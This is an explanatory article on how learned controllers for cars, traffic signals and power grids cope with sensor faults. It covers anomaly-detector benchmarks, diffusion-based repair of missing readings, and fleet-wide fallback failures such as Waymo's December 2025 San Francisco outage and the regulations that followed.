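Sisask and colleagues tried to get results similar to Gigaflow's with far fewer resources. Their best policy on Waymax collided in 2.20% of scenes, about five times Gigaflow's rate. On one set of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on a different map with somewhat different rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

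In training, each car's steering and acceleration responded up to 10% more or less strongly than the policy commanded, by a random amount the policy could not observe. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. A policy with perfect observations can therefore still fail if the car responds differently than it did in training, and random variation in training can prevent this.

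The policies also made poor decisions from correct observations. In 64 scenes with someone waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped 39% of the time. When the person was already walking across, it gave way in 85% of cases, usually by passing behind them, and drove in front of them in the other 15%. The reward contained no specific penalty for failing to give way.

Hiding part of the scene does not always change a driving policy's decisions. Sisask and colleagues removed give-way lines from a policy's observations in 63 encounters, and the policy gave way differently in only one. A fault in detecting those lines would look harmless in a robustness test, but only because the policy had never learned to use them.

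The perception software on the real car in Tartu does not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, so the policies receive no object labels and have to infer what an object is from its size and speed. This avoids the changing labels that confused Uber's software, but an error in the measured speed could still cause a wrong prediction. The simulator supplied perfect speeds and positions. Sisask and colleagues say future training must include hidden objects and detection errors, because both are unavoidable on a real road.

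Training on a wider variety of maps can also reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained by self-play on 10 maps caused collisions in 42.8% of test runs with rule-based traffic. The rate fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000, but did not improve further with 50,000 (3.8%). With only 100 maps, adding half an hour of human driving data lowered the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%. According to *SPACeR* (2025), differences from human behaviour are one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, because people may be unable to anticipate what the car will do.

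### One bad reading at the worst moment

In the braking example, a single false reading is harmless while the car still has distance to spare, but causes a crash if it comes at the last possible moment to brake. A test that corrupts readings at random will mostly do so at harmless moments, so some researchers look for the critical ones.

*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker that predicts the next states and actions, estimates how much damage each possible false observation would do, and attacks when the expected damage is greatest. Against a driving policy in the car-racing simulator TORCS, it had to falsify the observation at only one step. This shows that a short error can be enough to cause damage, but it does not show how often a natural fault would do the same.

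A policy's value estimates are a poor guide to which moments are critical. One common measure takes the estimated value of the best action and subtracts the average over all actions. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, point out two situations that it scores wrongly. A car following another at a safe distance, with vehicles on both sides, gets a high score because most other actions would cause a crash, although nothing dangerous is happening. Just before an unavoidable collision, the score is low because every action ends equally badly.

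They therefore trained a classifier on states that people had labelled as dangerous or safe, and used it to guide a search for failures of a learned driving policy on a simulated three-lane motorway. The search controlled the eight nearest cars, which could change lane, speed up, brake or carry on. Under a formal set of safe-driving rules, the policy responded improperly in a median of 32% of the steps leading to a crash with one starting arrangement, compared with 21% when the search was guided only by the distance to the car ahead.

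These percentages describe crashes that the search was designed to find, so they are not crash rates. The policy also observed the neighbouring cars' movements correctly, so this tests unusual traffic rather than sensor errors. A similar search over sensor errors could measure how many consecutive false readings a car can tolerate at each distance from a hazard, as the braking table does for one simple case.

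### Learning to work with a recovery routine

When a driving policy gets stuck, an outside routine can free it. In *CRRL*, Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026) studied how well a learned driving policy works with such a routine. They tested it only in the CARLA simulator, on one map.

The routine takes over after a collision, when the car leaves the road, or when its speed stays below 0.5 km/h for more than 50 steps. It then tries short, hand-written moves, including reversing. Fatima and colleagues first trained the policy with PPO to drive without the routine, then trained it further with the routine in place. During recovery, the policy received a bonus for actions with a low estimated risk of collision. They estimated this risk using a Bayesian network, fitted to driving logs, that models how factors such as speed, steering and distance affect the chance of a crash.

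The table gives the average reward over 20 episodes for each combination. Higher is better.

| Policy and routine | Straight road | Roundabout | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no routine | 92 | 57 | −48 |
| Original policy, moves tried in turn | −44 | −4 | −67 |
| Retrained policy, moves tried in turn | 51 | 99 | −4 |
| Retrained policy, move with the lowest estimated risk | 34 | 70 | 32 |

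Adding the routine to the original policy lowered the average reward in all three settings, most clearly on the straight road. After the routine moved the car, the policy often repeated the actions that had got it stuck. Retraining removed much of this conflict, which agrees with Oh and colleagues' finding that a policy should train with its safety filter in place. Choosing moves by estimated risk did not consistently improve the results further.

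Along with these gains, the retrained policy with the simple routine had between 155% and 607% more collisions than the original policy without it. On the straight road, the average rose from 0.85 to about 4 collisions per episode. Fatima and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the recovery moves and consider the rates too high for real use. At the roundabout, only 6% of recovery attempts got the car above 5 km/h within the time allowed.

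The retrained policy learned to avoid getting stuck, and to drive on after the reversing routine. The reversing moves remained fixed rules. In 9 of 20 roundabout episodes, the policy never needed the routine.

The experiment also did not include sensor faults. The routine got the car's speed and road position directly from the simulator, so it always had the correct state when it decided whether to step in. On a real car, a speed sensor frozen at 20 km/h would stop the routine from detecting that the car was stuck. A sensor frozen at zero would make a moving car appear stuck, and after 50 steps the routine could select reverse gear while the car was moving forward in traffic.

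## Can a wrong state be recognised and repaired in time?

A warning about a wrong reading helps only if it comes early enough for the response to finish before recovery becomes impossible. The time available, counted from the start of the fault, differs widely between the earlier examples.

| Example | Time before it is too late | Decisions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| One reading with the wrong sign, at x = 0.5 | Less than one step | 0 |
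| Sensor frozen at 0, with a deviation of 0.1 | 12 steps | 12 |
| Unrecognised pedestrian 40 m ahead, car at 15 m/s | 1.4 s | 14 |
| The same pedestrian, car at 20 m/s | 0.3 s | 3 |
| Side street with a dead detector | 2.5 minutes | 15 |
| Three power lines with low meters | Until a line fails, on average four months | About 35,000 |

The grid has no fixed deadline for repairing a wrong state, because a line can fail at any moment. If a detector takes six hours to find the faulty meters, the chance that a line fails in the meantime is about 0.2%. A detector that slow would be useless in a car. Responding also uses up some of the available time, as Uber's built-in one-second delay did in Tempe.

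### Comparing readings with predictions

Many detectors predict the next reading and measure how far off the prediction was. A common choice is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. Several neural networks learn from fault-free runs to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network gives a range of likely states.
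2. In operation, each network draws several guesses from its range.
3. The score is the squared distance between the next observation and the closest guess.
4. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

This method can miss a fault that makes the readings wrong but consistent. Suppose a detector has learned the exact rule of the running example, x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t). Once the sensor has frozen at 0, the policy does nothing and the detector predicts a reading of 0, which matches the sensor. The prediction error stays at zero while the true deviation grows past 1. A constant bias of 0.5 causes an error of 0.5 when it appears but only 0.1 at each later step, because later predictions start from a biased reading.

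Nasvytis and colleagues make the same objection about noise that is correlated over time. In their experiments, the leading detectors of the time failed to identify such noise. In one test, each error is 0.95 times the previous one plus a small random change. Suppose a detector predicts each reading by adding a known change to the last one. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 typically differ by 1.41 from one step to the next, but correlated errors of the same size differ by only 0.32. The detector therefore registers less than a quarter of the disturbance, even though the readings are just as wrong.

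### Collecting evidence over several steps

A cumulative-sum alarm adds up small errors that point in the same direction. At each step it calculates

g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + e(t) − ν − k),

where e(t) is the current error, ν is its normal average and k is a small allowance for random variation. The alarm sounds when g passes a threshold.

Suppose a bias has built up slowly and now causes a constant error of 0.1. If ν is 0 and k is 0.05, g grows by 0.05 a step and reaches a threshold of 0.5 after 10 steps. A single error of 0.3 raises g only to 0.25, and five normal steps bring it back to zero. A rule that reacts to any single error above 0.2 would flag this single error but miss the bias. Neither rule would detect the frozen sensor, because its prediction error is zero.

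DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues developed, uses no predictions:

1. It cuts each sensor's record into windows of several steps.
2. For each window it calculates hundreds of statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation with earlier values.
3. For each sensor, an isolation forest scores the result. This is a collection of decision trees that split the data at random, and an unusual window tends to end up alone after only a few splits.
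4. The final score is the average over all sensors.

A second version, DEXTER+C, adds a cumulative-sum alarm.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Kanade and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics per window with two: the window's mean and the similarity of its latest reading to the earlier ones. The similarity is s × exp(−d/σ²), where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest reading and the earlier ones, and s and σ set the scale. In the paper's tests, DEEDEE needed about 600 times less computation than DEXTER and was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong competing detectors.

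These two statistics suit the faults that prediction misses. A lasting bias usually shifts the mean. A frozen sensor makes d zero and the similarity as high as possible, which is suspicious if the readings normally fluctuate. But an empty side street at three in the morning also produces an unbroken series of zeros. A detector for traffic signals would need to account for the time of day, and even then, if a sensor failed during the quiet hours, the detector could not identify the fault until traffic returned.

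### High scores and late alarms

OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026, compares eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated moon landing. The detectors learned from 30 fault-free runs, and each fault appeared in 20 test runs, starting at step 166 of 500. The main metric, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty step a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a detector that perfectly separates faulty steps from clean ones gets 1.

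The clean steps for comparison come from the same point in a fault-free run, because some detectors' scores rise towards the end of every landing, with or without a fault. One detector's result fell from 0.901 to 0.539 when the comparison accounted for this rise.

| Fault | Added to | Highest AUROC | Alarm delay of that detector (steps) | Shortest delay of any detector (its AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
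| Random noise | Recording | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 (0.999) |
| Readings that drop to zero | Recording | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 (0.998) |
| Readings shuffled in time | Recording | 0.999 | 0 | 0 (0.999) |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Recording | 0.997 | 0 | 0 (0.981) |
| Late readings | Recording | 0.697 | 323 | 73 (0.533) |
| Stuck actuator | Running system | 0.919 | 45 | 32 (0.889) |
| Larger movement at every step | Running system | 0.927 | 297 | 27 (0.899) |
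| Larger movement after one action only | Running system | 0.636 | 334 | 146 (0.470) |
| Movement that grows gradually | Running system | 0.869 | 326 | 81 (0.799) |

A delay of 334 steps means the alarm never sounded before the end. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 272 steps. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score it gave to fault-free data held back from training, and most faulty steps scored below that. Lowering the threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. PEDM would have to flag an average of 38% of clean steps across the nine faults to catch 95% of faulty ones, and no other detector did better.

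Detection also depends on the size of the fault. When the simulator made each movement 15% larger than normal, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608, not far above chance. It reached 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size. A fault could endanger a grid or a car well before it became that easy to detect.

### Recorded faults and live faults

OOD-RL-Bench adds all its sensor faults to recordings of finished landings. The policy had acted on correct readings, so the faults could not affect its decisions or the later states. These tests measure how quickly a detector recognises a fault's pattern, but they can't show whether errors compound or whether the alarm would come in time to stop them.

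Testing a detector on a recording can also make detection look too easy. Adding a bias of 0.5 to a recording of the running example at rest raises every reading to 0.5. In the live system, the policy responds to the biased reading and soon brings it back close to normal, at about −0.14, as in the four-fault example. The detector then has a large difference to work with for only one step, and small ones after that.

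The four live faults changed later states, but they affected the actuator or the lander's movement and left the sensors working. Nasvytis and colleagues did add correlated noise to observations before the agent received them, and they measured accuracy and detection time. A controller's safety also depends on how often the alarm comes before the last step at which correct readings would still save the system, which they did not measure. In the running example, this could be measured by freezing the sensor during operation and counting the alarms that sound by step 12.

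### Newer detectors

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the comparison to 15 detectors and six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies per task. The main results cover three faults added to recordings (noise, missing readings and a sudden shift) and one introduced live (a stuck actuator).

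Their own detector, ACTI, predicts how the state will change and also works backwards from the new state to the old one. It compares both results with what is normal at that step of a run and averages the last 20 scores. The backward model added no measurable benefit, so they recommend leaving it out.

| Detector | AUROC | Alarm delay (steps) | Clean steps flagged if it catches 95% of faulty ones | Computing time per step |
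|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 11.1 | 12.8% | 0.002 ms |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 12.5 | 22.0% | 0.2 ms |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 46.4 | 20.6% | 18 ms |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 131.8 | 28.5% | 18 ms |
| Cumulative sum of deviations in the readings | 0.740 | 182.5 | 50.5% | 0.003 ms |

PEDM's delay is much shorter here than in the moon-landing test, partly because the faults differ and partly because the thresholds were much lower, allowing false alarms on about 5% of fault-free steps. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would also "detect" a fault after about 20 steps on average. ACTI's delay of 11 steps is better than that, but only by about 9 steps.

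The cumulative sums did poorly in the newer test, although Nasvytis and colleagues had found that DEXTER+C shortened detection time. The newer test's threshold for DEXTER+C may explain part of the difference, because it was based on the highest sum in each clean run, which is a stricter standard than 5% of steps. Neither comparison included DEEDEE.

ACTI relies on what is normal at each step, which would be harder to define for a grid or a junction because they run continuously and have no first step. The time of day might replace the step number, though weekends, holidays and weather would complicate the comparison.

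In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026), five people operated a real robotic crane for 240 runs, 160 of which included a collision or a weakened motor. AWARE combines prediction error with an estimate of the crane's physical properties, such as motor strength. Using only noisy cameras, it classified runs 26% better than the strongest competing method and identified the weakened motor in 88% of cases. An isolation forest that scored single states did no better than random numbers.

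External cameras give the detector information that a fault in the crane's own sensors can't corrupt. However, Beddow and colleagues excluded runs in which the cameras failed, such as when their view was blocked. The experiment therefore tests the detector on changes in the machine, not on wrong readings.

### Predicting the harm

Whether a reading is unusual does not reliably show whether it is dangerous, so *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) trains a monitor to predict safety violations directly. The monitor rounds the policy's estimates of the total reward to expect from each action, groups states with the same rounded values, and records which groups a run has visited. A random forest, another collection of decision trees, then estimates the probability that the run will end in a violation. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the estimate's confidence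 interval passes 50%.

| Task (1,000 runs each) | Violations predicted | Average steps left at the alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 104 | 11 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 132 of 132 | 74 | 2 |
| Motorway driving | 40 of 59 | 3 | 46 |

The predictions reached nearly their full accuracy about halfway through a run, but in the motorway task only three steps remained by then on average, and sometimes only one. Roughly half of the motorway alarms were false.

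None of these tests included a sensor fault. The monitor can warn only of dangers that the policy's estimates reflect. If a frozen sensor wrongly reports an empty road, the policy predicts a good reward, and the monitor, which relies on that prediction, gives no warning.

AnoSeqs, the anomalous-state-sequence method of Kweider and colleagues, applies detection earlier, during training. A detector learns what safe state sequences look like, and the policy then loses reward for entering sequences that look unusual. This can keep the policy further from danger, but it does not correct false sensor readings after training.

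### Eighty-six false alarms a day

A controller that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 86 false alarms a day. At the 5% rate in the ACTI tests, there would be 4,320. If a real fault occurs once a month, even a detector with the 0.1% rate that never misses a fault would raise about 2,600 false alarms for every correct one, and an operator would soon stop paying attention to its alarms.

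The number of false alarms depends on how often the controller acts. If 0.1% of decisions trigger a false alarm, a traffic signal controller that acts every ten seconds would have about nine a day, and a grid controller that acts every five minutes would have one every three or four days.

Waiting for a second alarm before acting can reduce the number of false alarms. At one decision a second, this adds only one second of delay, and if false alarms are independent, two in a row occur about once every 12 days. But false alarms often share a lasting cause, such as heavy rain or a football match, so the improvement would be smaller in practice. For a car at 20 m/s that can lose at most three decisions, one more step takes up a large part of the time available.

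Limiting false alarms to one a month would require a rate of about 1 in 2.6 million decisions. These studies have too little data to establish such a rate. The ACTI tests, for example, set each threshold from 20 clean runs, or at most 20,000 steps.

The acceptable number of alarms also depends on what an alarm triggers. Switching to a fallback 86 times a day would cancel much of the benefit of a learned controller, but replacing a suspect reading with an estimate might do little harm if the estimate is good.

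### Rebuilding the traffic state

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, developed a repair program that sits between the sensors and an unchanged signal controller. It uses a diffusion model. During training, the program adds noise to recorded traffic states, and a network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy state, earlier states and earlier signal actions. With missing sensors, the repair works like this:

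1. A separate detector flags the readings, and a mask marks which sensor channels have failed.
2. The program starts with random values in the failed channels.
3. The network estimates the noise in the whole state and removes part of it.
4. The program puts the measured values back into the working channels, with noise to match the current stage, and returns to step 3.
5. After the last round, the controller receives the completed state.

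Li and colleagues trained the model on several cities so that it can adapt to a new one with 50 to 100 samples. In simulations of Jinan and Hangzhou in China, they disabled either the western sensor or both the western and eastern sensors. The average travel time was 12.75% lower than with RobustLight, an earlier repair method from some of the same researchers. The table shows times in seconds for a version of the MaxPressure rule in the harder case, with half the sensors missing.

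| Traffic data | No repair | RobustLight | MDRC | Fixed plan, no sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 1,060 | 610 | 432 | 428 |
| Jinan 2 | 1,210 | 756 | 912 | 369 |
| Jinan 3 | 1,110 | 571 | 371 | 383 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 1,187 | 564 | 440 | 496 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 783 | 447 | 350 | 407 |

Repair was far better than no repair in every row, but on the second Jinan data set the repaired controller took more than twice as long as the fixed plan. Li and colleagues also tested two learned controllers. Across all three controllers and five data sets, repair beat the fixed plan in all 15 cases with a quarter of the sensors missing, and in 9 with half missing. So a city could reasonably repair small losses of sensor data and switch to a fixed plan for large ones, as the earlier detector-failure results also suggested.

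The speed results from the hardware test are encouraging. Roadside radars, a server and a commercial signal controller ran together for 9.16 hours and produced a decision in 99.79% of one-second cycles. Li and colleagues timed the repair program separately at about 28 milliseconds, which brings the total to about 38 milliseconds. The long run therefore shows that the control path works reliably, but not how traffic fares when a sensor fails and the program repairs its readings. In another test, they hid half of the 12 channels in an hour of real detector data. The model recovered much of the missing pattern, but they did not use the result to control any signals.

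In all of these tests, the simulation sent every corrupted reading straight to the repair program, so there were no missed faults, false alarms or delays. Repairing missing data also requires the mask in step 1, but a detector stuck at zero gives no sign that it has failed. A late alarm could also make the repair worse. In the roadside test, the model used the previous four states as context. If an alarm came 11 steps after a fault began, as ACTI's did on average, all four would already contain the false reading. The program would need to keep a longer record and start again from before the fault.

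### A plausible but wrong repair

A diffusion model fills gaps with values that resemble its training data. Suppose a side street normally receives 10 vehicles a minute, but 20 a minute are arriving after a concert. Its detector fails, the model supplies the usual queue, and the controller gives enough green for only 10 vehicles a minute. The real queue grows by 10 a minute and fills the 25-vehicle street in two and a half minutes, as fast as in the earlier example, where a street with normal traffic got no green at all. But the repaired reading looks normal, so it is less likely to make someone suspicious than a reading of zero at a busy hour.

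Individual repaired states can still be wrong under MDRC's mathematical guarantee, because it limits the distance between the overall distribution of repaired states and that of true states. If a queue has 2 vehicles half the time and 18 the other half, a model that picks 2 or 18 at random matches the distribution exactly but is wrong half the time.

Working sensors nearby reduce the danger if their readings help estimate the missing one. In the concert example, a detector at the upstream junction would count the extra vehicles, and a model trained on similar evenings could infer the longer queue. Where no such evidence exists, the program could generate several possible states and check whether they call for the same action. If 2 and 18 vehicles are both possible and require different green times, the controller should account for the uncertainty, for example by giving the street the longer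 green or handing over to the fixed plan. A time limit on repaired readings would also help, because the model's estimate becomes less reliable the longer the sensor is out.

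## What happens when many controllers need the fallback at once?

A fixed signal plan runs inside the cabinet at the junction, so a hundred junctions can switch to their plans in the same minute without slowing each other down. A person who answers requests from driverless cars can handle only one at a time, so a team large enough for normal demand may be far too small in an emergency. San Francisco had one on 20 December 2025, when a single fire disrupted the power supply, the traffic signals and a fleet of driverless taxis.

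### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers were affected at one point. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing.

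Waymo explained the sequence a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. Sometimes the software also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks when it had far fewer cars. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests came in a spike. A backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

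Waymo (2026) gave times and numbers in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city replied in February with its own records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines the two sources.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
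| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for more units |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed their normal level |
| After 17:14 | A stopped Waymo car delays an ambulance by 40 minutes |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day |

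Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of "over 1500" stalled robotaxis in its account of a hearing in March, but this is probably the number of stops rather than cars. SFCTA also reported at least 63 manual retrievals.

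The outage increased demand on the remote workers, who were the first fallback, and on every later fallback at the same time. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, including one call that lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA believes they spent most of the total time on hold. When the hotline failed to get a car moved, firefighters or police sometimes moved it themselves, on a day when the fire department received 58% more calls than average.

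Neither Waymo nor the city has traced the stops to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Waymo says the cars recognised the dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, saw no apparent software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". The cars' software waited for an answer because someone normally gives one promptly, but that evening the fallback didn't have enough capacity to do so.

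Lost cell service may also have contributed to the delays, since the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its January filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Hiring more remote workers could help with too many requests, but not with a car that cannot reach those workers.

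### How the queue grows

Suppose a team can answer 100 requests a minute and suddenly receives 150. The backlog after t minutes is

(150 − 100) × t,

and a new request waits for the backlog divided by 100. After 30 minutes, 1,500 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 15 minutes. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Waymo.

The backlog outlasts the surge. If requests fall to 60 a minute after half an hour, the team clears 40 backlogged requests a minute and needs another 37.5 minutes to finish. If requests fall to that rate after only ten minutes, the backlog is 500 and takes 12.5 minutes to clear. An early alarm is therefore valuable, and Waymo has since added one that reacts to a sudden rise in requests about dark signals.

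In a real fleet, a waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue cannot be longer than the number of cars. Suppose 800 cars each drive for five minutes between requests. With no waiting, they would send 160 requests a minute. If the team can answer only 100 a minute, the system settles with 500 cars driving and 300 waiting, because 500 driving cars send 100 requests a minute. The table ignores random variation.

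| Answers a minute | Cars driving | Cars waiting | Wait per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 800 | 0 | None |
| 100 | 500 | 300 | 3 minutes |
| 75 | 375 | 425 | 5.7 minutes |
| 50 | 250 | 550 | 11 minutes |

Halving the answer rate from 100 to 50 a minute nearly quadruples the wait. The rate of useful answers could fall during an emergency because the team takes longer to judge chaotic junctions, or because some answers don't release a car. A car that gets its answer while blocked by another stopped car may have to ask for confirmation again later. If this happens to a quarter of the answers, a team giving 100 answers a minute releases only 75 cars a minute.

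Soon after the outage, Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. He speculated that poor handling of the queue could create "spiraling delays" beyond those a staff shortage would cause. To clear such a jam, the operator has to release the cars in the right order, which is difficult if its software treats each one separately.

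Waymo's staffing relies on requests arriving at different times. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February 2026 about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They give advice, which the car's software can reject. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a specialised group among them, the Event Response Team, can move a stopped vehicle. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to give supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars or a date for increasing its capacity.

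If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people could give 140 answers a minute across all of Waymo's cities. The 800 cars in the example would send 160 requests a minute if every dark signal triggered one, but only 16 if one in ten did. Reducing unnecessary requests can therefore help more than adding staff. Waymo has reduced requests by marking blackout areas for its cars, so the software needs fewer confirmations there.

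This remedy also removes a check. Little is lost if the remote workers almost always confirmed what the software was about to do. But if they often stopped a car from driving into a junction at the wrong moment, the change reduces congestion and raises the risk of collision. In its accounts of the outage, Waymo does not say how often the workers overruled the software.

### Common causes

Safety figures for a single unit can hide the risk to a fleet. Suppose 100 controllers share a fallback that can serve ten of them at once, and each needs it in 1% of hours. If the failures are independent, more than ten controllers need it in the same hour about once in 18,000 years.

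Now suppose that a tenth of each controller's failures come from a cause that affects all 100 at once. Each controller still needs its fallback in about 1% of hours, but all 100 now need it together in 0.1% of hours, or about once every six weeks. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. More testing of individual controllers cannot reveal it, because only the timing of failures across controllers has changed.

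Many of the problems that trigger a fallback can affect a whole fleet of learned controllers at once. Cars with the same trained network tend to have trouble with the same unfamiliar scenes. Identical cameras lose visibility in the same downpour, and a failed mobile network cuts off every car in the district. In San Francisco, the outage also affected the fallback itself, because it hit the facilities to which Waymo's cars return.

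A fault within one company can have the same effect. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Independent faults would almost never stop that many cars in one evening. Police blamed a "system failure", whose cause was still under investigation the next day (Reuters, 2026). Some passengers spent up to two hours trapped in cars on overpasses and elevated roads, according to Gioino (2026) in Fortune.

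Cars that stop to wait can create the next common cause of failure. During San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, Waymo cars idled in gridlock until their batteries ran out and then blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). A remote worker cannot get a car with a dead battery moving again by giving it advice. In November, heavy rain flooded several streets and Waymo cars blocked junctions. This time the company paused its service for the whole city, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Engadget, 2026).

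Some shared causes are easier to remove than others. A company can connect its cars to two mobile networks and its depots to different substations. It could also run different policies in different parts of the fleet, but it would have to test each one separately. All of them might still fail to handle the same flooded street.

### From the grid to the road and back

The San Francisco failure spread from one infrastructure to another. A grid fault darkened the traffic signals, the dark signals led to requests from cars, and the waiting cars delayed buses and emergency crews. A Waymo car also got in the way of firefighters at the burning substation where the failure began. Nothing in the city's account suggests that this prolonged the outage, but a worse blockage could delay the people who restore the power.

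Designers sometimes propose giving up central control to make linked infrastructures more resilient. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, a position paper by Ding and Pournaras (July 2026), argues for this approach. Each controller would learn from its own observations and rewards and exchange summaries, such as network parameters, with a few neighbours. In the main example, a road network with a learning controller at each junction, the other junctions could carry on with local information if one junction or communication link failed. The paper contains no simulation or experiment.

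Ding and Pournaras name two conditions for success. The first is credit assignment, or working out which controller's action caused a result. A traffic signal controller may earn a good local reward for clearing its own queue quickly while overloading the next street, and if it receives only local feedback, it cannot easily detect the harm. The second is communication that still works during a disruption. When messages arrive late or not at all, controllers act on old information and a local problem can spread.

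Decentralisation removes the central computer as a single point of failure, but junctions that share a power supply or telephone network could still fail together. Averaging neural network parameters with neighbours, a method Ding and Pournaras describe, could also make the policies more alike, so that they fail in the same situations.

One proposed fallback is for controllers to switch temporarily to conservative behaviour when communication becomes unreliable. If a network fails, they may all switch at once. On a power grid, 100 batteries that each stop supplying 2 MW would remove 200 MW in one step, although each battery's response is reasonable on its own. Generators that disconnected to protect themselves similarly made the Iberian blackout worse. Operators can reduce this risk by staggering the switches, provided the equipment can safely wait. Ding and Pournaras call for tests with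 communication failures, partial controller failures and attacks, which would be a good opportunity to check for the effects of simultaneous switching.

### What the rules require

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. They must also submit a structured argument that their vehicles and operations are safe, meet standards for remote staff, and report vehicles that become immobilised. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

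These rules address some of what went wrong in December, especially the long waits on Waymo's hotline. But an operator could answer every call within 30 seconds and still have nobody free to move the car, and a car that is boxed in or has an empty battery cannot leave a zone when ordered to. The DMV's announcement lists no test of a large part of a fleet needing help at once. The Fourth of July gridlock came three days after the emergency provisions took effect, and San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

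Cities cannot impose such a test themselves because the state has full authority over driverless vehicles (KPBS, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026). In November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways because of how its cars drove around police vehicles and roadworks, not because of a shortage of remote help. In July 2026, federal standards on robotaxis that block first responders were still a proposal (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

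The European Union's AI Act covers grids and signals more directly than cars. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in road traffic management or electricity supply. Developers must test high-risk systems and make them as resilient to faults as possible, and the Act mentions backup plans as one way to do so. The EU has postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

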